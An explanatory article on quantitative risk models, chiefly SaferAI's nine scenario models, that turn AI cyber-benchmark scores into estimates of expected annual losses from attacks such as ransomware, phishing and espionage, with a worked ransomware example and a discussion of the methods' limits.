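# Quantitative risk models linking AI cyber capability to expected harm

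## What these models estimate and the terms they use

Quantitative risk models of AI-enabled cyberattacks estimate how much damage attackers would do in a year with help from an AI system of a given ability. The estimates start mostly from test results. AI developers and academic groups give AI systems a list of hacking tasks and publish the share each system solves. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks in the Cybench test.

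A hospital or an insurer cannot tell from an AI system's score on one set of cybersecurity puzzles whether to expect twice as many ransomware attacks next year, the same number with a higher success rate, or no change. To get from the score to the damage, somebody has to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, what they would use the AI for, and what a break-in costs the victim. A quantitative risk model writes down those steps and puts a number on each.

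AI developers mostly do not quantify risk. Under their safety policies, if a test shows that a system has reached a capability threshold (a level of ability set in advance), the developer adds safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine cyber risk models built by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They object that a developer who never measures the risk cannot know how far the safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. SaferAI wants to be able to put numbers on expected harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give an example: if a system scores above some mark on a benchmark, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit, and people could more easily tell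 if it was wrong than if the claim were only that risk will rise "significantly".

### Risk, hazard and harm

The vocabulary is much older than the AI systems. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

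R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In the cyber models, a scenario is one kind of attack, defined by the attacker, the target and the method. One scenario would be a criminal group breaking into small companies through a flaw in a public website and then encrypting their files. Another would be an intelligence service stealing documents from a defence ministry.

Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and risk includes the chance that the danger turns into loss. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to everyone, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. An AI system's ability to find and exploit software flaws is a hazard, and harm is the bad outcome that somebody suffers.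 On this view, a capability score is a stand-in for the hazard and belongs among the inputs of a risk model, and reporting it as the result leaves out the attackers, their targets and the route from one to the other.

SaferAI measures harm in a single unit, US dollars, which makes its scenarios comparable. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that cyberattacks can also cause psychological, reputational and physical harm, and can kill people when they hit critical infrastructure. Kaplan and Garrick had earlier allowed for several kinds of damage at once, which makes the answer more complicated.

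Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, said that any list of scenarios is incomplete and that the ones to worry about are those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a category called "other", with its own probability. The same criticism applies to cyber models. SaferAI's nine scenarios are a selection from a much larger set, so adding up their losses would not give the total cost of AI-assisted attacks.

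### The four-factor formula

For a single scenario the basic calculation is short:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

These four quantities are the risk factors. The first two multiply to give the number of attempted attacks a year, the third is the share that succeed, and the fourth is the average loss from each success. To use invented numbers, if 200 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success causes a loss of $1 million, the expected annual loss is 200 × 10 × 0.1 × $1 million = $200 million.

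"Expected" here refers to the average over all the outcomes the model allows, weighted by how likely they are. Losses in any particular year may therefore differ from $200 million. Engineers often use this kind of figure. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* describes an often-used definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequences, in euros per year where the consequences have a monetary value.

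Kaplan and Garrick thought that definition misleading because it can give very different risks the same value. Suppose a single state-backed group makes one attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success and $20 billion in damage if it succeeds. The expected annual loss is again $200 million. But the ransomware groups in the first example cause fairly steady losses that insurers can price, whereas the state-backed group causes no damage in most years and, rarely, a disaster. A government would prepare for the two quite differently. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to report a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage, and then a family of such curves to show how unsure they are. SaferAI's models go some way towards this by producing a distribution of losses for each scenario as well as an average, although people still quote the average.

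### Baseline and uplift

The models account for AI by changing these factors. The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers have no AI, or none that helps them noticeably. Uplift is the change from that baseline, in one factor or in the total risk, when attackers use AI of a given ability.

Suppose that in the ransomware example AI draws in some new groups, speeds up the existing ones, makes their attacks work more often and lets them go after somewhat richer victims:

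| Risk factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected annual loss | $200 million | $540 million | 2.7 |

The loss nearly triples even though no factor rises by more than half, because the increases multiply. The total risk with AI is $540 million a year, and the marginal risk, the part that AI adds, is $340 million. It helps to check whether a source is quoting total or marginal risk, and whether it gives dollars or a ratio. Tripling a loss of $1 million a year adds only $2 million, while a 10% rise in a loss of $1 billion a year adds $100 million.

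Murray and colleagues also classify uplift by what it changes. Efficacy uplift is a higher probability of success, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better-defended victims.

SaferAI's cyber report defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. In its models, those attackers have complete access to the system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they run a modified version of a freely downloadable system. Real criminals will adopt AI less evenly. SaferAI also idealises the baseline by assuming that any AI attackers have cannot solve even the easiest benchmark task the models consider. To support this assumption, Murray and colleagues note that most of their crime statistics predate widespread use of AI by attackers,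 and that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. That score is still above zero, and if AI already contributed to some of the recorded losses, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too small.

### Describing the attack and the attacker

Probability of success is the hardest of the four factors to estimate as a whole, because an attack is a series of different tasks. SaferAI therefore breaks the estimate into stages taken from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains and describes as based on real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as guessing them.

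The edition that SaferAI used has 14 tactics. A ransomware group might use six of them: get into one office computer (initial access), run its own program there (execution), gain administrator rights (privilege escalation), spread to the company's servers (lateral movement), copy the customer files out (exfiltration), and encrypt the data left on the servers (impact). The other eight are reconnaissance, resource development (getting hold of tools and infrastructure), persistence (keeping a foothold), defense evasion, credential access, discovery (learning what is on the network), collection, and command and control. Attackers can skip tactics, return to others several times, and depart from the order in which MITRE lists them, which makes it hard to give each tactic a single probability.

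MITRE has since changed the catalogue. In April 2026, it split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). Its October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on enterprises. SaferAI's results for individual tactics refer to the older list.

SaferAI classifies attackers on a scale that the research organisation RAND (2024) devised for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI developers can prevent theft of their systems' trained parameters. The scale ranks operations by their resources and capabilities in five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which even those states mount infrequently. In SaferAI's scenarios, OC2 attackers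 steal data with purchased passwords, OC3 attackers use ransomware, and OC4 attackers sabotage critical infrastructure.

RAND acknowledges that these levels are coarse. They mark points on a continuum, and OC3 alone includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. The levels also describe operations rather than people, so SaferAI has to convert them, defining an OC3 attacker as one who would carry out operations of OC3 level at most. Estimates for the top of the scale have less evidence behind them, which is a bigger problem for anyone estimating losses. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what attackers up to OC3 can do than about OC4 and OC5, and many of the national security experts among them said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND has still kept the scale, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,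 Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five levels.

### What the benchmarks ask

A key risk indicator is a measurable result that a modeller uses to infer the value of a risk factor. SaferAI's indicators are scores on two benchmarks.

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, a format from hacking competitions. In each task, a piece of text called the flag is hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants prove they have broken in by producing it. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics and exploitation. SaferAI ranks the tasks' difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. Murray and colleagues call this measure noisy. Some tasks take long because they are tedious, and the fastest team in a competition is not typical.

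BountyBench is closer to real work. It contains 40 vulnerabilities from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. The AI system has to detect a flaw, exploit it or patch it in real code. The tasks have no recorded solve times, and bounty size was a poor guide to difficulty, so SaferAI had to make its own difficulty ranking.

Neither benchmark tests a system's ability to deceive people. Two of SaferAI's nine scenarios begin with phishing, in which the attacker tricks a person into handing over a password or opening a file. Murray and colleagues list the lack of a suitable phishing benchmark among the limitations of their models.

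### Where the numbers come from

There is no established way to convert a Cybench score into a number of ransomware attacks, and there is little data on losses traceable to AI. The modellers therefore use expert elicitation. They ask specialists to estimate each factor, given an AI system that can solve a particular task, and to state how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that this is common practice in the nuclear power industry, where serious accidents are also too rare to estimate probabilities from past events.

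Kaplan and Garrick justified the use of expert judgment by reserving "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and using "probability" for a degree of belief. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. An expert can hold such a belief about an event that has never happened, which is why Kaplan and Garrick called probability "the science of handling the lack of data". Nuclear risk assessment is only a partial precedent for AI, because engineers design a reactor from parts whose workings they understand, and Touzet and colleagues stress that AI developers have no such blueprint of their systems.

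Three approaches are in use. Stage-by-stage models, of which SaferAI's are the most detailed, estimate how much AI helps at each step of an attack and use those estimates to calculate a yearly loss. Other estimates are based on the current total cost of cybercrime and how much AI might add to it. The third approach, developers' capability thresholds, does not include a loss estimate. Some researchers propose informing these thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain variables and give each one a probability distribution that depends on the others.

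## SaferAI's method: modelling each stage of an attack

SaferAI argues that risk should be quantified because capability thresholds don't measure it or the effect of any safeguard on it. Murray and colleagues also object that developers assess each capability in isolation. A system might stay below the thresholds for finding software flaws and for planning a long operation, yet still be of real use to a criminal who needs both. A risk model that follows an attack from beginning to end can account for both abilities.

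Regulators cannot set a numerical limit on how often AI may cause serious harm while developers report only what their systems can do. Aviation has such a limit. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a single aircraft flying continuously, that is less than once in roughly 114,000 years.

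SaferAI's most modest argument, and perhaps its best, is that estimating numbers helps experts find where they disagree. Two experts can agree that AI "significantly" helps ransomware gangs even if one means 20% more victims and the other means ten times as many. If both have to estimate a number for each part of the attack, they may discover that they agree about how often break-ins succeed and differ only about how many new gangs will appear, which they can then debate.

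Locating a disagreement only requires experts to answer the same questions, but a legal limit on expected damage requires roughly correct totals. For now, SaferAI mainly claims that its models help locate disagreements. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which stage of an attack defenders should worry about most.

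### Choosing nine scenarios

The method has six steps: choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate the baseline, pick measurable indicators of AI ability, estimate what AI changes, and simulate the total.

SaferAI describes a scenario by its actor, its target and its vector, which is the route the attack takes. It took the actors from RAND's scale of operational capacity. For targets, it took lists of critical sectors from American and British security agencies and grouped the sectors by how attackers would approach them. Banks, hospitals, shops and IT companies, for instance, all count as financially attractive and rich in data. For vectors, it began with a list other researchers had compiled from Google's incident data, but its entries were mostly single steps. Phishing, for example, gets an attacker a password, but most of the loss comes from what the attacker does next. SaferAI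 and its advisers therefore wrote out whole attacks.

According to the methodology paper, these categories allow 560 combinations. SaferAI narrowed them down by favoring kinds of attack that had happened before and removing near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations (hobbyists generally cannot attack critical infrastructure). It kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the list over several rounds.

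| Scenario | Attacker | Target | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Financially attractive, data-rich organisations | Deceptive messages and business email fraud |
| Data breach | OC2 | Financially attractive, data-rich organisations | Purchased passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| Initial access broker | OC2 | Financially attractive, data-rich organisations | Phishing and password-stealing malware; the broker sells the stolen passwords |
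| Denial of service | OC3 | Financially attractive, data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Small-business ransomware | OC3 | Small enterprises | Flaw in a public-facing application, then data theft and encryption |
| Large-business ransomware | OC3 | Large enterprises | Flaw in a public-facing application, then data theft and encryption |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Small critical facilities | Crossing from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
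| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Large critical facilities | Crossing from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| Espionage | OC5 | Defence, government and communications | Malware that changes its own form, then data theft |

SaferAI paired the two ransomware scenarios, and also the two infrastructure scenarios, to see whether AI would let the same attackers move up to bigger and better-defended victims.

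Because SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, its finding that AI raises the risk in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. SaferAI also preferred attacks with a history, which pushes the results the other way by leaving out really new attacks. For example, experts suggested to SaferAI that AI agents might one day attack self-driving cars with AI-driven worms, but none of the nine models covers that. Murray and colleagues defend the omission by saying that they are looking only twelve months ahead, and that novel attacks will probably be a small part of the risk in that time.

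### Breaking an attack into stages

SaferAI models an attack using ATT&CK tactics, which are coarse stages, with at most 14 to estimate. It also considered drawing a detailed tree of the steps in an attack on one typical company network. Security specialists often draw such trees, much as engineers who study reactors or aircraft map everything that has to go wrong for an accident to happen. SaferAI decided against this because a single network cannot represent the variety of real ones, there is little data at that level of detail, and a full tree would need more expert estimates than anyone could collect.

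SaferAI includes a tactic in the model only if failing at it would make the attack fail. The small-business ransomware model omits persistence because a gang that works quickly doesn't need long-term access. Defense evasion matters, but SaferAI doesn't model it as a separate stage because the other stages' estimates already include the chance of detection. Counting it again would make attacks look harder than they are. SaferAI omits credential access for a similar reason.

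SaferAI keeps reconnaissance and resource development in the model but sets their probability of success at 100%. A gang that fails to find a vulnerable company or get the tools it needs never launches an attack, so these failures reduce the number of attempts instead. But if AI helps a gang choose better victims, the experts have to remember to raise the success rates of later stages, because reconnaissance is already at 100%.

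How finely to divide an attack is a matter of judgment. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a benchmark. But experts who estimate whether an intelligence service will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such services, including methods they could not list. If the modeller replaces that question with five narrower ones, the estimate leaves out routes that nobody thought of. Different experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, in which case the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. SaferAI therefore does not divide tactics any further when it models state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

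Where SaferAI does split a tactic into techniques, it combines them by one of three rules. Take two techniques that succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 (invented figures):

- AND applies when the attacker needs both. The probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- OR applies when either is enough and the attacker can try both. The attacker fails only if both fail, so the probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. For any number of techniques it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ).
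- CHOICE applies when either is enough but trying one rules out the other, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attacker. The probability lies between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on how often attackers pick each technique.

The OR rule treats the attempts as independent. If the same alert security team would stop both techniques, the second adds little to the attacker's chance of success, and the true figure is closer to 0.5 than to 0.7. SaferAI also leaves out the allowance that such models normally include for unlisted routes to success.

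### Estimating the baseline

The figures for a world without useful AI come from police and government reports, security companies, consultancies and the specialist press. These sources record successful attacks better than failed ones, because criminals do not publish their failures. The records are also incomplete because many victims keep quiet and companies cannot report break-ins they never noticed. Sources also give very different values for what looks like the same statistic, often because they define an "attack" differently. SaferAI attaches a range to each best guess to allow for these problems.

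One cybersecurity expert then reviews each baseline model in full, and SaferAI typically accepts the expert's proposed changes. To test this kind of review, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasoning behind them, and the one reviewer tested objected to all three. That reviewer was reading critically, but a reviewer can spot a falsified probability and still miss a genuine estimate that is wrong by a factor of two, especially when reviewing a finished model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this risk of anchoring and suggest that several experts could build separate models and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

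### Choosing the indicators

The next step is to find something measurable about an AI system from which experts can infer its effect on each factor. SaferAI chose benchmarks over three alternatives. The first was uplift studies, in which researchers compare a group of people who are given an AI system with a group who have none. These studies measure the system's effect much more directly, but they are expensive, and each applies to one AI system that a better one soon replaces. It is also impossible to run a realistic uplift study of an intelligence service attacking a foreign ministry. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, is also expensive, and its results go out of date just as quickly. Reports of real incidents involving AI were too scarce.

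SaferAI therefore chose to use benchmarks that meet several conditions. The best systems must still score well below the maximum, because a test that every system passes cannot be used to compare them. Other researchers must consider the benchmark credible, and its tasks must resemble the work of a real attack. The scoring method must stay fixed, because if a second AI system grades the answers, replacing that grader changes what the old scores mean. Researchers must also be able to rank the tasks by difficulty, so that the hardest task a system can solve can indicate its general level.

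SaferAI examined 24 benchmarks and benchmark families. It excluded most of them because they consisted of multiple-choice questions, which do not resemble an attack, or because they relied on AI graders. It used Cybench and BountyBench.

Each factor is then matched to one of the two benchmarks. In the small-business ransomware model, BountyBench informs initial access, execution and privilege escalation, as well as the number of attackers and their attempts. Cybench informs lateral movement, impact and the financial damage. Some of these matches are good, since BountyBench tasks involve exploiting public-facing software, but others were made because every factor needed an indicator. SaferAI pairs ransom payments with Cybench because the benchmark includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might give a gang more leverage in the negotiation. Murray and colleagues concede that neither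 benchmark suits the purpose and that the size of ransoms may be unrelated to AI ability. Experts therefore have little evidence for estimating how an AI's ability to solve a puzzle changes the ransom that a logistics company with 150 employees will pay.

### Asking what AI changes

SaferAI picks five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, it asks experts how likely a criminal group would be to get through a given stage of an attack if the group had full access to an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. A system counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that task and on all easier ones. The experts should also consider what else such a system could probably do, beyond the skill the task tests.

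In each answer, the expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. For example, an expert might estimate a 65% probability of gaining entry, with 75% confidence that the true probability is between 40% and 80%.

The experts' answers form a lookup table from benchmark level to risk factor. When a new AI system comes out, someone can test it on the two benchmarks, read off the values (interpolating where necessary) and recalculate the loss without consulting the experts again. The table also covers abilities that no system has yet.

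Filling in the table takes a lot of work. The small-business ransomware model has ten factors that AI might change, each estimated at five levels, so each expert makes 50 sets of estimates and then goes through them again. To save effort, SaferAI does not ask about any stage that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. Even so, it used nine human experts for this scenario only, and simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. It also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

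### The chance that the whole attack succeeds

Write s₁ for success at the first stage, s₂ for success at the second, and so on. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, and the probability of that is

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any set of events.

The probability of passing each stage has to be estimated given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all companies have such poor security that an attacker always gets through both of two stages, and the other half stop every attacker at both. Attackers pass each stage half the time, so multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 25%. Yet attackers get through both stages at half of the companies. Anyone who passes the first stage must be inside a poorly protected company, so the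 probability of passing the second, given the first, is 100%, and 50% × 100% gives the correct answer of 50%.

SaferAI asks experts for the probability of each stage given only the previous stage and the benchmark level B, or P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B). If every stage is necessary and the order is fixed, this is equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier stages, because an attacker who has completed the fourth stage must have completed the first three. Real attackers go back and repeat stages, so it is an approximation. The experts also have to give a single figure for all of an attacker's uses of a tactic in one attack, even though a gang may need to move between computers a dozen times and the second move is usually easier than the first.

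### From ranges to a simulated loss

SaferAI fits a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range so that a computer can draw random values from it.

For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, whose density at a value x between 0 and 1 is proportional to

x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1)

The parameters α and β set where the curve peaks and how far it leans to one side. With α = 3 and β = 2, for example, the most likely value is 67% and the mean is 60%. The curve can lean either way, and it cannot produce an impossible value such as 110%.

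The number of attackers or the cost of an attack has no such natural ceiling. Here SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with a most likely value m and the constraint

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer adjusts the curve's limits, a and b, until the curve puts the right amount of probability between the expert's low and high figures. The limits normally end up outside those figures.

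In SaferAI's ransomware model, the mean baseline number of attackers is higher than the most likely number. The most likely number is 10, with a 5% chance of fewer than 1 and a 5% chance of more than 40. Even if 1 and 40 were the outer limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5, which is 35% above the most likely value. The fitted limits are wider, so the mean is higher still. Experts tend to give the most likely value when asked for an estimate, and an average loss calculated from those values alone would ignore the long upper tail.

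The simulation then runs many times. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get an expected annual loss. Using only one expert per run keeps each person's views intact. Suppose Anna expects 10 attackers with a 5% success rate and Ben expects 30 with a 15% success rate. If each attacker makes one attempt, Anna's figures give 0.5 successful attacks and Ben's give 4.5, for an average of 2.5. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, half of the runs would pair one person's number of attackers with the other's success rate, a combination neither of them expects. The average would fall to 2, and the high and low results would become rarer. People who think AI is powerful are likely to give high figures throughout, so mixing their answers with other people's would hide how far apart the experts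 are.

Each draw produces a possible value for the average yearly loss, so the spread between draws shows how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses vary from year to year. If the 95th percentile is $1 billion, the experts' answers together imply a 5% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion. This doesn't mean that losses will exceed $1 billion in one year out of twenty. Murray and colleagues note that an estimate of how often yearly losses exceed a given amount may be more useful to decision-makers. They also suspect that experts thinking about averages do not allow enough for rare catastrophes, and would like future versions to model those separately.

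### Small-business ransomware without AI

The attacker in SaferAI's worked example is a criminal group of about ten people with resources of around $1 million. It works as an affiliate, using ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operation and giving that operation a share of the ransom, typically about a fifth. Its victims have 75 to 250 employees, revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and sound basic security. The group steals files before encrypting them, so it can threaten both to publish the data and to withhold the decryption key.

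SaferAI estimates the number of such groups by starting with ransomware affiliates. It assigns 150 affiliates to each of the three largest ransomware operations and 50 to each of five others, for a total of 700. About a third of these, rounded down to 200, are ten-person groups of the right ability. Of those 200, 40% target companies of this size, leaving 80. 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, leaving 32, and 29% of the 32 get in through a flaw in public-facing software, leaving about 10. Using 200 instead of 10 as the number of attackers in the model would overstate the loss twentyfold.

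Some of these reductions rest on weak evidence. SaferAI assumed that 40% of groups both steal and encrypt data, but called the evidence unclear. One of its sources found a second form of extortion in 41% of attacks, while three found data theft in 83% to 96% of cases, some of which may have involved no encryption. Using 80% instead would double both the number of groups and the final loss.

SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways:

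- Working capacity: an attempt takes about five person-days on average, and six of the ten members work on attacks. That would allow six attempts a week, which SaferAI thought too many for a small group to manage. It halved the figure, which gives about 150 a year.
- Past successes: three or four successful attacks per person per year, with one attempt in ten succeeding, imply about 350.
- Income: a group that needs one paid ransom a month would have to make about 400, since only some 30% of victims pay.

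It settled on 200 and gave most weight to working capacity.

The table below lists the stages of the attack, with SaferAI's most likely value and 5th to 95th percentile range for each. The last column shows how many of 1,000 attempts would remain after each stage.

| Tactic | Probability of success | Range | Attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, resource development | 100% | none | 1,000 |
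| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% | 600 |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% | 300 |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% | 210 |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% | 179 |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% | 116 |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% | 104 |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% | 94 |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% | 80 |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% | 64 |

The probability of success is therefore 6.4%. Nearly four in five attempts fail at initial access, execution or privilege escalation, the stages with the widest ranges. No published statistic directly gives the success rate for any of these stages. For instance, SaferAI set the success rate for execution at 50% after weighing how many companies have detection software against how often skilled attackers get past it.

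With 200 attempts a year, each with a 6.4% chance of success, each group would succeed about 13 times a year. This is well below one of the model's own sources, the estimate from past successes, which assumed three or four successes per person, or 30 to 40 for a group of ten.

SaferAI estimates the damage per successful attack by adding the average ransom to the cost of recovery, including lost business. It puts the mean ransom payment at $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, so the average across all successful attacks is $165,000. It takes the recovery cost, $650,000, from a survey by the security company Sophos. The total is $815,000, about four-fifths of it for recovery. An earlier edition of the survey asked companies about their most significant attack, so the figures may be too high.

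Multiplying everything, with the damage rounded to $0.8 million, gives the baseline:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

SaferAI checked the model against criminal income. The model implies about $2.1 million in ransoms per group. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who work as affiliates earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the actual figure for 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are reassuringly close, but the check covers only ransoms. Most of the estimated loss is the cost of recovery, for which there was no comparable total.

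### The same attack with AI

SaferAI publishes AI-assisted values for two levels of ability. The first matches the best scores available when it ran the models in late 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench). The second is saturation, where the AI system can solve every task in both benchmarks. The values below come from the simulated experts. The AI columns show the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

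| Factor | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI at saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Execution | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
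| Impact | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 ($192,000–$1.14 million) | $625,000 ($223,000–$1.28 million) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.84 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.53 million) |

SaferAI does not state whether the AI-assisted figures in the ransom row account for the chance that the victim refuses to pay. They almost certainly do not, because they are so much larger than the baseline average of $165,000, so the table compares them with the $550,000 that a paying victim hands over.

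Most of the changes are small, and the simulated experts give reasonable explanations. How far an intruder can spread depends largely on how the company has divided up its network, and whether a victim pays depends on its finances, its insurers and the state of its backups. A more capable AI system doesn't change any of these. With the AI of late 2025, the success rate of execution and the number of groups have the largest proportional increases, about a fifth each. At saturation, the number of groups rises by about three-quarters, far more than any other factor.

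Multiplying the stage values together, as SaferAI did for the baseline, gives too high a success rate for the AI of late 2025. The most likely values of the nine uncertain stages give an overall rate of more than 10%, while the simulation gives a most likely rate of 1.6%, with a range from 0.4% to 15%. The stages' ranges are so wide that in almost every draw at least one stage comes out far below its most likely value, which lowers the whole product. The gap illustrates why Murray and colleagues call it statistically unsound to combine most likely values across experts and factors.

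The simulated totals are as follows:

| Expected annual loss | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI at saturation | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimate for the AI of late 2025 isn't comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose upper end is about 200 times its lower end. To measure uplift, SaferAI simulates the baseline as well and divides one mean by the other. The two rows of the table are comparable because they use the same calculation, and the most likely loss nearly doubles between them. The nine human experts who worked on this scenario expected AI to add far more to the loss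 than the simulated experts did.

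## What SaferAI's nine models estimated

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used only simulated experts. It prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented professionals, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human cybersecurity expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative, warn readers not to treat them as a forecast, and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

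SaferAI tabulates dollar figures only for small-business ransomware. For all nine scenarios, it charts the mean loss with AI divided by the mean baseline loss.

### The two levels of AI

For the lower of the two levels, SaferAI placed the best AI of October 2025 on its difficulty rankings. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. SaferAI treated this as solving roughly the easier half of the benchmark, up to a task that took the fastest human team 43 minutes.

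BountyBench was more awkward because the best system SaferAI knew of had solved some hard tasks but missed easier ones. Of the 47 tasks that SaferAI had ranked from easiest to hardest, the system had solved only the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. SaferAI added up these ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks total no more than that. The first 14 ranks total 105, and adding the 15th would make 120. The October 2025 estimates therefore assume an AI that solves the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although the real system had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues expect that they have understated the best AI of the time, because nobody had published BountyBench results for newer systems. Both scores are now at least a year old.

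SaferAI uses the hardest task in the BountyBench ranking to represent saturation of that benchmark. For Cybench it uses the 38th of 42 tasks, which is slightly short of full saturation.

### Where the expected loss rose

With the AI of October 2025, the expected annual loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in the phishing scenario, in which a single amateur with a few days to spare and at most $1,000 gets into a company's email, finds a genuine invoice and changes the payment details. One of SaferAI's historical examples is a man who diverted $470,000 by posing as a construction company worker. According to the simulated experts, existing AI could help such an attacker write convincing personal emails and gather information about the recipients.

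That is plausible, but neither benchmark tests those skills. The largest estimated uplift is therefore in a scenario where the benchmark scores are a poor guide, and it depends mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5's assumptions about AI in general.

Across the nine scenarios, SaferAI found no pattern of AI helping weaker attackers more or stronger attackers more, although the phishing result might suggest that it helps weak attackers most. The comparison is a weak test because the scenarios also differ in their targets and methods. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who analysed 832 accounts to study how attackers use AI, also question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of the risk an attacker poses.

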